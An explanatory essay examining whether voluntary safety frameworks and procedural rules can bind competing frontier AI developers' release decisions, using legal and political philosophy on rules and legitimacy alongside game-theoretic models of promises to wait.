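# Whether voluntary procedural rules can constrain frontier AI release decisions among competing developers

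## What a release decision is and what a voluntary procedural rule does to it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A release decision is the developer's choice of when to make such a model available, to whom and in what form. Since September 2023, several developers have published safety frameworks, which say how they will test their models for severe risks and what they will do at each level of capability. Most did so before any law required it. Developers compete for customers and investors, so a company that keeps its own rules may fall behind one that has none, or one that drops its rules as soon as they become a disadvantage.

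Three American companies lead the field at the end of 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta, xAI and Amazon also build large models, as does Alibaba in China. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from all three leaders within ten days: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), in the Hindi daily Amar Ujala, counts 44 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between January and 18 November, or about one a week. That count includes small, cheap models as well as flagships, but it suggests that if a developer delays a release by a month, several rival products will come out in the meantime.

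### From internal use to published weights

Developers usually deploy a model in stages, starting with their own staff. Internal use already matters for safety, because a thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) has the complete model. California's Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers to describe how they review risks before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The wording appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

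Developers often give selected partners access next. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass its verification programmes and to enterprise customers who use it through a security product. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with more safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and TecAdmin reports that it went on general sale the same day. A developer can therefore make different release decisions about the same trained model.

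With both partner access and general access, the model stays on servers run by the developer or its cloud partners, so the developer can revoke access. xAI's framework mentions revoking user accounts and temporarily shutting a system down. Anthropic's includes drills for restricting access in an emergency. Revoking access prevents further use of the model but can't undo what users have already done with it.

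A developer can also publish a model's weights, as Amazon did with one model in 2026 (Shivam, 2026, *AI in 2026*). Anyone can then download the model, copy it, retrain it and run it on their own hardware, and the developer can delete its original file but cannot disable the copies. Of the four steps, this is the only one that a developer cannot reverse at all, and a theft of the weights has much the same effect. OpenAI's framework reflects this difference by treating a release of weights as a change that can call for a fresh review. The company's testers are then meant to retrain the model themselves, as an outsider could.

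### What a safety framework contains

A typical framework starts with a few ways a model might help cause a catastrophe, most commonly by assisting with biological weapons, assisting with cyberattacks, or automating AI research. For each one, the developer sets a capability threshold, describes the tests that will show whether a model has crossed it, and lists the security and safeguards that a model above the threshold needs. The developer also states when it will stop if the safeguards are not ready, and who decides.

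METR looked for nine such elements in the twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025. All twelve had provisions on accountability and on updating the framework. Nine set capability thresholds and nine gave conditions for halting deployment. Eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities when testing it. In other words, every company had written down how it might change its rules, and a quarter of them had not written down when they would hold a model back. (Those were Magic, Cohere and Nvidia, none of them among the leaders, so the gap is less alarming than it sounds.)

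Frameworks mix different kinds of rules. A procedural rule governs how the company must make the decision. Under Microsoft's framework, staff send executive officers a recommendation and a file on the model's capabilities with and without safeguards, and the officers make the final decision. A threshold rule ties a required response to a measurement. To be deployed, an xAI model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted biology and chemistry questions in an internal test. An outcome rule specifies the result and lets the developer choose how to achieve it. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, for example, agree to go ahead only if the systemic risks are acceptable.

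In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal theorist Frederick Schauer (1991) compares two instructions to a police officer. An officer told to ticket anyone who drives faster than 55 miles per hour only has to measure speeds, while one told to "ensure safe driving" has to decide what safe driving is. An outcome rule that uses the word "acceptable" is much closer to the second instruction, and so are many threshold rules when read in full. Under its framework, for example, OpenAI will not deploy a model above its "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The trigger is firm, but the company has to judge when the risks have been minimized enough.

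### How a rule can bind someone who disagrees with it

A voluntary rule makes a difference when an executive weighs all the considerations, concludes that the company should release, and holds back because of the rule. An executive who wants to wait anyway doesn't need one. What kind of reason could make it sensible to hold back despite concluding that the company should release?

The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed an answer in 1975. People weigh ordinary reasons for and against an action. Raz added the exclusionary reason, which he defined as a "second-order reason to refrain from acting for some reason" (quoted in Kiesewetter 2024, *Exclusionary Reasons and the Balancing View of Ought*). In Raz's example, Colin promises his wife that in decisions about their son's education he will act only for the boy's interests. Colin badly wants to leave his job and write a book, but he can't afford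 to if he pays school fees. Suppose his reasons favour a free school if the book counts, and a school with fees if it doesn't. His promise excludes the book, so on the usual reading of Raz, he should choose the school with fees.

The excluded reasons still exist. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, stresses that a parent in this position still bears the cost of the fees, which remains a real reason against paying them. Likewise, the revenue forgone and a rival's launch next week remain real reasons to release for a developer that has promised to let test results alone settle the decision. The promise only bars the executive from treating them as grounds for breaking the rule.

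Heuer identifies two further features of promises. First, a reason that the promise does not exclude can still outweigh it. Someone who has agreed to meet a friend for lunch may cancel because an elderly relative urgently needs help, but not because a neighbour is giving a nice brunch. How much a release rule binds therefore depends on which reasons it excludes. A framework that rules out revenue as an excuse but allows "a competitor has already released something similar" leaves a broad exception. Second, a promise excludes reasons only as grounds for breaking it, so keeping it for a selfish reason is not wrong. An executive who follows the release rule purely to avoid bad press has still obeyed it, so the rule can work without anyone having the right values.

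Not everyone accepts Raz's idea. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that deliberation never needs exclusionary reasons. Kiesewetter defends the simpler view that a person ought to do whatever the whole balance of reasons supports. He argues that if an excluded reason tips that balance, and the person cannot satisfy both it and the exclusion, then stronger reasons outweigh the exclusion. If Kiesewetter is right, a company's promise to wait is one reason among others in a release decision, and a large enough commercial gain can outweigh it without anyone having reasoned badly.

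Schauer's defence of rules survives this objection because he takes the perspective of the rule's designer. He treats a rule as a generalisation that people keep applying even where it fails to serve its purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it also excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. If an official could set the age limit aside whenever it seemed to give the wrong result, it would be only a rule of thumb.

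Schauer argues that a rule can be worth keeping even if it sometimes gives the wrong result, because people who can override it also make mistakes, and may make more of them. A procedure that produces six errors in a thousand decisions is better than one that produces ten, even if each of the six looks silly at the time. He grants that it may be rational for the person making a decision to do what she thinks best, but it can be just as rational for the rule's designer to prevent her, even if she is not persuaded. The argument depends on how often the rule and the people overriding it would err, and nobody has a good estimate of this for AI releases, where the decisions are few and the worst outcomes have not happened.

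### Two executives and one borderline test

Suppose a company tests its new model on 400 restricted biology questions and the model answers 21 of them, or 5.25%. If we treat the questions as a random sample, the model's true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 7.5%. Two executives, one cautious and one eager, would handle this result differently.

When executives have free discretion, the release decision depends entirely on who has the job. A cautious executive waits, while an eager one releases the model for defensible reasons: the figure is within the margin of error of 5%, a rival launches next week, and the safeguards will improve anyway.

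If the company has a rule like xAI's, which forbids release unless the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 questions, a score of 21 out of 400 means both executives have to wait, even though the eager one would have released. The eager executive may be right that the true rate is below 5%, but under the rule that no longer justifies a release. Had the model answered 19 questions, the rule would have required nothing, and the two executives would again have made different decisions.

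Suppose instead that the company has no numerical limit but requires the written agreement of an independent reviewer. Neither executive can release the model alone, and both would get the same answer from the same reviewer, so the choice of executive matters much less. The decision now depends heavily on who the reviewer is, because the procedure sets no standard for approval. A lenient reviewer will approve a model with 21 answers and perhaps one with 40.

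People's values also influence the decision in other ways. Someone has to decide what counts as an answer, and if a grader reclassifies two vague replies as refusals, the count falls from 21 to 19. Someone also decides how hard to push the model during the test. METR warns that without a dedicated effort, evaluations may significantly underestimate what a model can do, so an eager team can get a lower count by stopping early, without cheating or even noticing. Finally, if the eager executive has the authority to amend the rule, raising the limit from 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 lets the model pass with the same 21 answers.

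Existing frameworks mostly keep final approval inside the company. Among those that METR compared, Cohere's chief executive delegates the final say to the chief scientist, Amazon's senior leadership makes a go/no-go decision, and Naver leaves the decision to its board or the board's risk committee. G42 has a governance board made up of four of its own officers. These people may well be independent of the team that built the model, but they are not independent of the company that wants to sell it.

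### The four powers

The example suggests asking who has the power to adopt a rule, to judge whether its condition is met, to change it, and to penalise a breach. A rule is voluntary to the extent that the developer it binds holds these powers.

Schauer gives a reason to worry when one party holds all four. He writes that rules have little or no role when the same decision-maker makes and applies them. Rules matter once different people have different jobs, because a rule is a way of telling one of them that a decision belongs to another. A rule does not function as a rule for an institution that may set it aside whenever following it seems not to serve the rule's purpose.

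Voluntary frameworks can still have value, although Schauer's argument, taken literally, implies that they are all worthless. A board can bind a chief executive, and a chief executive can bind a product team, even if the company as a whole answers to nobody. Schauer also thinks it reasonable for a decision-maker to restrict her own choices in advance, for fear that she will underestimate her own errors later. But his argument does show that a voluntary rule is weakest at the top of the company, among the people who can rewrite it.

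Developers do use their power to decide whether to adopt a framework and when to change it. According to a December 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had agreed to the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments but had not published a framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. Outsiders may be unable to tell an honest update from a convenient one, though frequent revision is not in itself a bad sign, since the science of testing moves quickly and a framework from 2023 would be a poor guide today. Penalties are mostly internal too. OpenAI's framework promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when the company confirms a breach, and the company decides what is appropriate.

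Different parties can also hold these powers, so a rule can be voluntary in one respect and compulsory in another. In the version of its policy that METR compared, Anthropic committed to commissioning an outside review roughly once a year. The company chose to adopt that rule and could change it, but the reviewer was to judge whether Anthropic had followed its own procedures, though not whether its decisions were right. Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer in California to write, publish and comply with a framework, but lets the developer choose the thresholds.

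## When a fair process makes a decision legitimate

If a developer follows its published procedure and releases a model that many outsiders think it should have delayed, the procedure may still give them a reason to accept the decision, much as the losing side usually accepts an election result. In the philosophical sense, a legitimate decision-maker has the right to decide even when a particular decision is wrong. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish this from a sociological sense, in which an institution is legitimate if people widely believe it has the right to rule. Whether a procedure is fair is a separate question from whether the company will follow it.

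### Cakes, trials and bets

In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) distinguishes three kinds of procedural justice. In perfect procedural justice, there is a standard for a fair result that doesn't depend on the procedure, and the procedure is sure to meet it. For example, if several people want to share a cake equally, one of them can cut it and take the last piece. The cutter will make the slices equal because otherwise he would get the smallest. In imperfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard, but no procedure always meets it. A criminal court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but even a well-run trial can convict an innocent person. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard for the result. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money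 is fair, whatever it is, because the procedure was fair.

A release decision is mostly like a trial. Whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon is a question of fact, and a company's tests can be wrong in either direction. A developer can follow every step of a good procedure and still release a dangerous model or withhold a harmless and useful one. When one person cuts a cake and the other chooses first, the cutter has a reason to cut evenly, because an uneven cut leaves them with the smaller piece. By contrast, a developer that releases too early collects the revenue, while much of the harm may fall on people who never used the model.

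Other parts of the decision have no agreed standard. People disagree about how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting in return for faster medical research, and testing the model won't settle that. The gamblers in Rawls's example chose to play, but most people exposed to a frontier model's risks did not, so a fair process isn't enough to make the answer fair. Pure procedural justice suits smaller questions, such as who gets early access. If a company has room for 50 testers and 200 equally qualified laboratories apply, a lottery gives a fair result whoever wins.

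Rawls also insists that a fair procedure makes its result fair only if people actually carry it out. We can't call a distribution of money fair just because fair bets could have produced it, since they could have produced almost any distribution. Similarly, a developer that skips its review may be right that the model would have passed, but it can't claim the legitimacy that carrying out the review would have given its decision.

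### Why not flip a coin?

The philosopher David Estlund objects that a coin flip is also fair. It favours nobody, yet few people would want to settle a murder trial or the release of a powerful model that way. If people ought to accept the decisions a process produces, part of the reason must be that those decisions tend to be better than random ones.

One reply is that a fair process gives each person a say, while a coin flip doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Estlund answers by imagining a full discussion, followed by a random draw of one participant's vote to decide the matter. This procedure responds to people's opinions and gives everyone an equal chance, but most of us would still rather count all the votes.

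A fair process can help make a decision legitimate because officials who give reasons and hear objections treat people with respect, even if their decisions are no more accurate. This respect matters when people disagree about values. It matters much less when the question is whether a model can help design a pathogen, because a hearing doesn't protect anyone if the tests of the model are no more accurate than chance.

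To illustrate Estlund's demand, suppose that 10 out of every 100 models are too dangerous to release. Flipping a coin for each model would, on average, release 5 of the dangerous ones and block 45 of the safe ones. A test that catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10% of the safe ones would release 2 dangerous models and block 9 safe ones. A reviewer who approves everything treats all applicants alike but releases all 10 dangerous models. Nobody knows the real rates for AI releases, which also made Schauer's argument about errors hard to apply. But a developer can publish enough about its tests for outsiders to judge whether the tests are likely to do better than a coin flip.

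In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund argues that knowing more than others does not by itself give someone authority over them. He asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The question clearly applies to developers, who know more than anyone else about their own models. Estlund holds that a process has authority if it tends to do better than chance and if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept that it does. That authority covers individual mistakes too, just as a jury's verdict stands even when the jury got the facts wrong.

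### Deciding when people disagree about justice

Buchanan and Keohane write about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules and attach consequences to breaking them without the backing of a world government. Their members disagree about what justice requires. If each member supported only institutions it considered fully just, they might end up with none, and progress towards justice needs institutions that work. Buchanan and Keohane therefore look for a standard less demanding than full justice that people with different moral views can share.

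Buchanan and Keohane reject three simple standards of legitimacy for global institutions. The consent of states isn't enough, because many states are tyrannies with no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic states counts for more, and Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution without it is illegitimate. But this isn't enough either, because a weak democracy has little choice about joining the World Trade Organization, and officials make many decisions that no voter has authorised. Global democracy isn't feasible, because there is no global public and no political structure through which it could decide.

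Their alternative starts with minimal moral acceptability, which requires that an institution not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of the least controversial human rights. They add comparative benefit, which roughly means that the institution does better than the feasible alternatives, and integrity, which roughly means that it lives up to its declared procedures and aims. People outside the institution must also be able to challenge its goals and get them revised. Keohane later adapted the standard to places with neither strong government nor genuine democratic publics.

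A safety framework could meet much of this standard. It probably does better than having no rules, though a well-enforced law might do better still. Integrity is harder to achieve, because it requires a company to keep to its framework even when that becomes expensive. A modest rule that a company keeps may therefore do more for its legitimacy than an ambitious one that it drops.

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin worked on a case closer to that of an AI developer. In the 1990s, private American health insurers were refusing to pay for some treatments, and patients wanted to know what gave a company the right to refuse. No agreed principle says whether to fund an expensive drug for a few people or cheaper care for many. In 1997, Daniels and Sabin proposed four conditions under which people would have reason to accept such a limit:

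- **Publicity:** the insurer publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that people looking for fair terms would accept as relevant, such as how well a drug works for its cost.
- **Revision and appeal:** patients can challenge a decision, and the insurer can change it in the light of new evidence.
- **Enforcement:** someone makes sure that the insurer meets the other three conditions.

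They allow the enforcement to be voluntary or public, so their account doesn't rule out self-regulation from the start.

The relevance condition is hard to meet for a developer under competitive pressure. An insurer can cite cost because money spent on one patient is not available for another. A developer can't expect the public to accept "we wanted the revenue" as a reason for releasing early. It could say that a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead, and people might accept that as relevant if it were true. But any developer can say this about its rivals, including one that only wants the revenue. To meet the publicity condition, the developer would have to publish its evidence about the rival along with its reason.

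An insurer that wrongly refuses a drug can agree to pay for it after an appeal, and a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Once the developer has published the weights, an appeal can't undo the release, so any hearing has to take place beforehand. Publicity is also riskier than in health care, because a full account of the information a model produced in a biology test could help someone misuse it. A confidential government review avoids that risk, but it doesn't give the public reasons they can examine.

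### Authority over people who never accepted it

An insurer's patients had at least joined its plan, either themselves or through their employers. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that when a private company makes rules with public effects, better procedure can't substitute for authorisation by a political community. One of his examples is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions and publishes reasoned opinions. Abiri accepts that such a board can make moderation less arbitrary, but denies that it can justify Meta's having so much power over public speech. He cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who similarly argued in 2016 that even when companies adopt fair procedures, their authority doesn't come from the consent of the governed.

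A frontier model can harm people who never agreed to its developer's terms. If an attacker uses the model to break into a hospital's network, for example, the hospital is harmed without having agreed to anything. The developer therefore can't defend the release as a company that makes word processors could, by saying that it governs no one because its customers accept the terms and everyone else can ignore the product.

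As the reply implies, though, a company needs much less authority to hold a model back than to release one that puts strangers at risk. Abiri's objection is therefore strongest against procedures that authorize a release, and much weaker against those that only add ways to stop one. Restricted access falls in between, because a company that chooses who may use a powerful cybersecurity model also decides who goes without it.

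The developer could also reply with an argument from Buchanan and Keohane. If legitimacy always required full democratic authorisation, no international institution would have it, and the world would have to do without some valuable ones. Likewise, if no public body is ready to judge AI releases, an open and competent company process may be the best available for now. This defence is weaker in a country whose legislature could set up such a body next year.

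Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that the requirements for legitimacy depend partly on which communities must accept an institution's authority. Approval by a developer's board might satisfy its staff and investors, but not a foreign government or a hospital's patients.

A company could also hand over part of the decision. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scale for how much power a company gives to a democratic process, such as a panel of citizens chosen by lot. At level 0, the company decides alone, and at level 1, the panel advises it. At level 2, the company must carry out the panel's decision unless it uses a veto or amendment procedure fixed beforehand. At level 3, the decision is binding. At level 4, a condition set in advance triggers the binding process automatically, and at level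 5, democratic bodies also control when and how to use such processes.

Ovadya and colleagues mention that a company could place release decisions at level 2. Companies have so far tried something more modest. Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI system, and used one of the resulting clauses to train a model that it deployed. The public advised on how a model should behave but had no say over its release. Ovadya and colleagues also warn that a company could bind itself to a bad decision if the participants are ill-informed or unrepresentative, which is close to Estlund's worry about the coin.

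Abiri wants public institutions to write the important rules, through statutes, agencies or industry codes that a regulator supervises. He also wants them to explain the rules in terms that ordinary people recognise and to provide an impartial body to hear challenges, with guaranteed access to the records and a jurisdiction that the company can't narrow. That would go well beyond a panel whose decisions the company may veto. His objection that a company cannot give itself authority over everyone else by improving its own procedure seems right, but the procedure may still prevent bad releases.

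### Rating the developers' commitments

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied criteria of this kind to six existing arrangements: risk scores in American criminal sentencing, the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices that use AI, the EU's AI Act, international nuclear inspections (as a possible model for AI), the UK's AI Security Institute, and the voluntary commitments of the leading AI developers. For the voluntary commitments, Rost looked at the pledges companies made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, and at the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

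He asked the same six questions about each arrangement and rated the answers strong, adequate, strained or failing. "Strained" means an arrangement partly meets the requirement but has gaps it cannot close without reform. "Failing" means no working mechanism meets the core of the requirement. The medical-device rules, which had the fewest poor ratings, are a useful comparison.

| Dimension | Question, in brief | Voluntary commitments | Medical-device rules |
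|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do decision-makers give public reasons that those affected could accept? | Failing | Adequate |
| Accountability | Must they answer to an independent body that can impose consequences? | Failing | Strong |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or halt the AI system? | Strained | Strong |
| Non-domination | Can the people affected challenge decisions effectively? | Failing | Adequate |
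| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the level where it works best? | Strained | Adequate |
| Resilience | Does the arrangement have back-ups if one part fails? | Failing | Strained |

The only other "failing" among the 36 ratings went to the UK institute for corrigibility, because the institute can't block a release that it considers unsafe. The developers were rated slightly higher on corrigibility because they can correct their own systems, and several have delayed or restricted releases after internal tests. Rost concedes that another rater could reasonably have marked them as failing too. On accountability, he cites Anthropic's May 2025 policy revision, which outside observers described as a weakening. No external body could demand an explanation or impose a penalty.

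Rost did all the rating himself, using his own framework, and presents the results as hypotheses for other raters to test. He also acknowledges that the voluntary commitments both cover the most capable systems and have the weakest institutions, so six cases cannot show which of the two explains the low ratings.

A bigger problem is that the legitimacy rating is a restatement of Abiri's objection and adds no evidence for it. Under Rost's criteria, an arrangement fails if private actors exercise quasi-governmental power without democratic authorisation, so any purely private scheme with that much power would fail, however well its members ran it.

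The accountability rating rests on more evidence, but Rost overstates his case by calling self-reporting the only mechanism. By December 2025, Anthropic's policy included a commitment to regular outside review. He also discusses California's Senate Bill 53 as a source of incident reports but omits its requirement that large developers comply with their own frameworks. A fairer rating might be "strained", though hardly "adequate", because neither the review commitment nor the legal requirement gives an outsider the power to stop a release.

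### A name, a date, a number and a stop

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want every developer to answer three questions publicly. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An answer counts only if it meets four requirements. It must name a person with defined authority, not just a committee or job title. It must give the date the arrangement took or will take effect. It must include a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also describe a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation, or state that nobody has done either. Under the first requirement, Amazon's "senior leadership" and G42's four-member governance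 board would not count as decision owners.

The demand for evidence comes from a familiar research finding that organisations often adopt respectable procedures and carry on as before. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They also do not treat a high number of stops as a good score, because it could reflect either vigilant supervision or careless work earlier on.

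A developer can publish these answers on its own. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to publish how long each new generation of systems took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Later, a contract would give a supervisor inside each company the power to halt certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. The supervisor would be paid from a pooled fund and would not report to the chief executive. Legislation would eventually make the arrangement last. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a supervisor with strong powers may not use them, as when the Swiss regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but did not take its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023.

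This test is easier to apply than Rost's, and a well-written policy is less likely to satisfy it. But it measures whether somebody can stop a release, and is little help in judging whether they stop the right ones. A named executive with a dated record of stopping two releases could still approve the one that most needed to be stopped. Personal responsibility may also push people towards whichever decision is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues respond that reviewers should judge the decision by the evidence and warnings available at the time, not by how it turned out. That is the right approach if a release process is imperfect in Rawls's sense, since even a sound process will sometimes lead to a bad outcome.

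The evidence that the proposal would work is thin. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older safeguards, including referees, quarantine and product recalls, and found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. But they picked familiar examples, so they probably left out rules that one party adopted and soon abandoned. They say that the theories they draw on don't establish that their measures will work, and they disclose that three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review.

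### Accepting a decision and keeping to a process

The best-known evidence that fair treatment affects behaviour comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler, who surveyed Chicago residents in the 1980s about their dealings with the police and courts. People who thought the process had been fair were more willing to accept the result, even when it went against them, and more likely to regard the authorities as legitimate. Abiri draws on Tyler's later work to list what seems to make the difference: an explanation people can follow, a chance to be heard, neutrality and respectful treatment.

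These findings are about what people accept, and people can accept things they shouldn't. Abiri reports a study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, in which legal formalities, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made even policies as controversial as online censorship seem more legitimate, though fair treatment had a larger effect. A developer could likewise win public trust with published rules and a review board that have little effect on its decisions.

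The people in Tyler's research were also subject to other people's decisions. A product team waiting for a safety review is in a similar position, and a fair hearing may well help it accept the delay. A chief executive who can rewrite the review process is in a different position, because nobody above her will make her follow it. If she considers the process fair, she still has a reason to follow it, perhaps even one that excludes other reasons in the way Raz described.

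A process can make a developer comply without making its decisions legitimate, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a bank lends a developer money on condition that an insurer approves every release. The developer will probably comply because it needs the loan, but the public has gained no new reason to accept its decisions. Suppose instead that a well-informed citizens' panel, with a fair claim to speak for the people at risk, advises the developer to wait. The developer can ignore the advice if nothing obliges it to comply.

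Legitimacy can still help with compliance indirectly. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that moral support for an institution may last longer than support based on self-interest, because self-interest changes with circumstances. For a voluntary release rule, that moral support would have to come from people the company needs, such as researchers who might resign or customers who might leave. Daniels and Sabin made enforcement a separate condition for a similar reason. An insurer can publish its reasons and hear appeals while that costs little, but patients still need some assurance that it will do the same when denying coverage would save it a lot of money.

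## Why competition strains a promise to wait

A developer that promises to hold a model back until its safeguards are ready doesn't yet know what its rivals will do. It may lose very little if they also wait, but if they release first, it may lose customers it can't win back. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when such a promise is likely to last.

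### Two developers with unfinished safeguards

Suppose developers A and B each have a new model whose safeguards aren't finished. Both have promised to wait, and each must now decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to hold the model or ship it. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with A's first and B's second.

| | B holds | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A ships** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

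If B holds, A gets 8 by shipping and 6 by holding. If B ships, A gets 3 by shipping and 1 by holding. Shipping is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both ship and end up with 3 each instead of 6. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. More trust wouldn't solve it, because A gains 2 by breaking its promise even when it is certain that B will keep its own.

The payoffs include everything the developer cares about, including keeping its word. If A's leaders care more about keeping the promise than about the extra 2 they would gain by breaking it, these payoffs are wrong for A, and it will keep its promise. The dilemma describes a company for which the promise is one reason among others, as in Kiesewetter's account, and is outweighed by commercial reasons.

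Now suppose somebody can fine a developer for shipping early. If the fine is f and the chance of detection is q, shipping costs qf more on average. A then gets 8 − qf by shipping alone and 3 − qf by shipping alongside B, so holding is better in both cases once qf exceeds 2. With certain detection, any fine above 2 is enough. If only one breach in ten is detected, the fine has to exceed 20, which is more than twice what the developer could earn from the model and may be more than it can pay. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, make a similar point about catastrophes: a company may give too little weight to damage that it could never afford to pay for.

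### Giving someone else the power to punish

A commitment is credible if others can rely on it because the promiser would be worse off breaking it than keeping it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can therefore gain by giving up some of their freedom. One of his examples is a company's legal "right" to be sued, which helps the company because nobody would lend to it or sign a contract with it if the courts couldn't make it pay.

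Douglass North and Barry Weingast applied this idea to the English Crown in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). Stuart kings had trouble borrowing because they could rewrite the terms afterwards, and in 1672 Charles II stopped repaying many of his bankers. After the revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and he soon lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Historians still argue about how much of the increase was due to the new constitution, since the country was also at war and needed the money. But lenders had much more reason to trust a king who could no longer cancel the debt alone.

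A voluntary safety framework is closer to the king's word before 1688. If the developer judges whether it has broken its own rule and decides the penalty, it effectively sets both q and f, and it has the most reason to set them low when an early release is worth the most. It could make the promise more credible, for example, by depositing money with a third party and forfeiting it if an independent reviewer finds a breach. The rule would still be voluntary, but the developer would no longer control the penalty.

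### When the same rivals meet again

Developers release new models several times a year, so a rival can respond to a broken promise at the next release. Suppose A and B play the same game each round, and each holds until either one ships, then ships in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let w be the weight a developer gives to each round compared with the one before.

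If A holds forever, it gets 6 in every round, worth 6/(1 − w) in total. If it ships now, it gets 8 once and 3 in every later round, worth 8 + 3w/(1 − w). Holding is at least as good when w is 0.4 or more, so a developer that cares even moderately about the next release won't give up 3 in every later round to gain an extra 2 today.

The weight reflects both impatience and the chance of another round. For companies that expect to compete for years, it should be well above 0.4 from one release to the next. Impatience alone therefore shouldn't prevent cooperation, but slow detection might. If B needs k rounds to notice the breach, A gets 8 in each of them, and the condition becomes wᵏ ≥ 0.4. The minimum weight rises to about 0.63 with two rounds of delay and 0.80 with four. B will notice a public release the same day, but may take much longer to find out that A skipped its tests or that A's staff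 have been using a stronger model internally.

Retaliation must also leave A worse off than if it had waited. If the early release gives A a large enough lead to still earn 5 per round after B responds, the minimum weight rises to two-thirds. If A still earns 6 or more, no weight is high enough, because B's response leaves A no worse off than waiting would. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played only once, and so weaken the reasons to cooperate.

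After a breach, both developers would do better to forgive and start holding again than to follow the grim trigger and ship forever. If A expects forgiveness, the threat deters it much less. But a rule with no forgiveness could turn one misunderstanding into a permanent race.

### Waiting if the others wait

In a single round, a developer that ships alone might get 5 instead of 8 if customers distrust a product that its rival considered too risky to release. A would then prefer to hold if B holds, since 6 is more than 5, and to ship if B ships, since 3 is still more than 1. This is an assurance game, in which each side will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. The outcome is stable if both hold or if both ship.

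If A thinks B will hold with probability p, holding is worth 6p + (1 − p) to A and shipping is worth 5p + 3(1 − p). Holding is the better choice when p is more than two-thirds.

Waiting is harder to justify when there are more rivals. Suppose one early release spoils the arrangement for everyone, and each rival independently waits with probability 0.9. Three rivals will all wait with probability 0.729, which is above the two-thirds A needs to justify waiting. With four, the probability falls to 0.656, so A should ship even though it considers each rival 90% reliable. In the assurance game, A still does better by waiting, but only if the rivals are more reliable than that or their choices are linked. For example, if all four would wait after seeing the same alarming test result, the chance that they all wait could be close to 0.9. A weak rival's release may also matter less than assumed here,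 since it wouldn't take many customers from the leaders.

Askell and colleagues use the general form of this calculation to find five things that make cooperation more likely: greater trust (p), a higher payoff when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss for someone who cooperates alone, a smaller gain for someone who defects alone, and a worse outcome when everyone defects. In the assurance game above, changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in the direction listed lowers the required trust from two-thirds to one-half. So a company that can't change its rivals' intentions may still be able to make holding back less risky.

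A developer can also promise to do whatever its rival does. If A binds itself to match B's choice in the original prisoner's dilemma, B gets 6 by holding and 3 by shipping, so it holds. The promise works only if A sees B's choice before making its own. A must also be unable to back out, because it would still rather ship when B holds. Even if A sometimes misreads B's choice, B does better by holding as long as A's chance of a false alarm when B holds and its chance of missing a breach when B ships add up to less than 60%.

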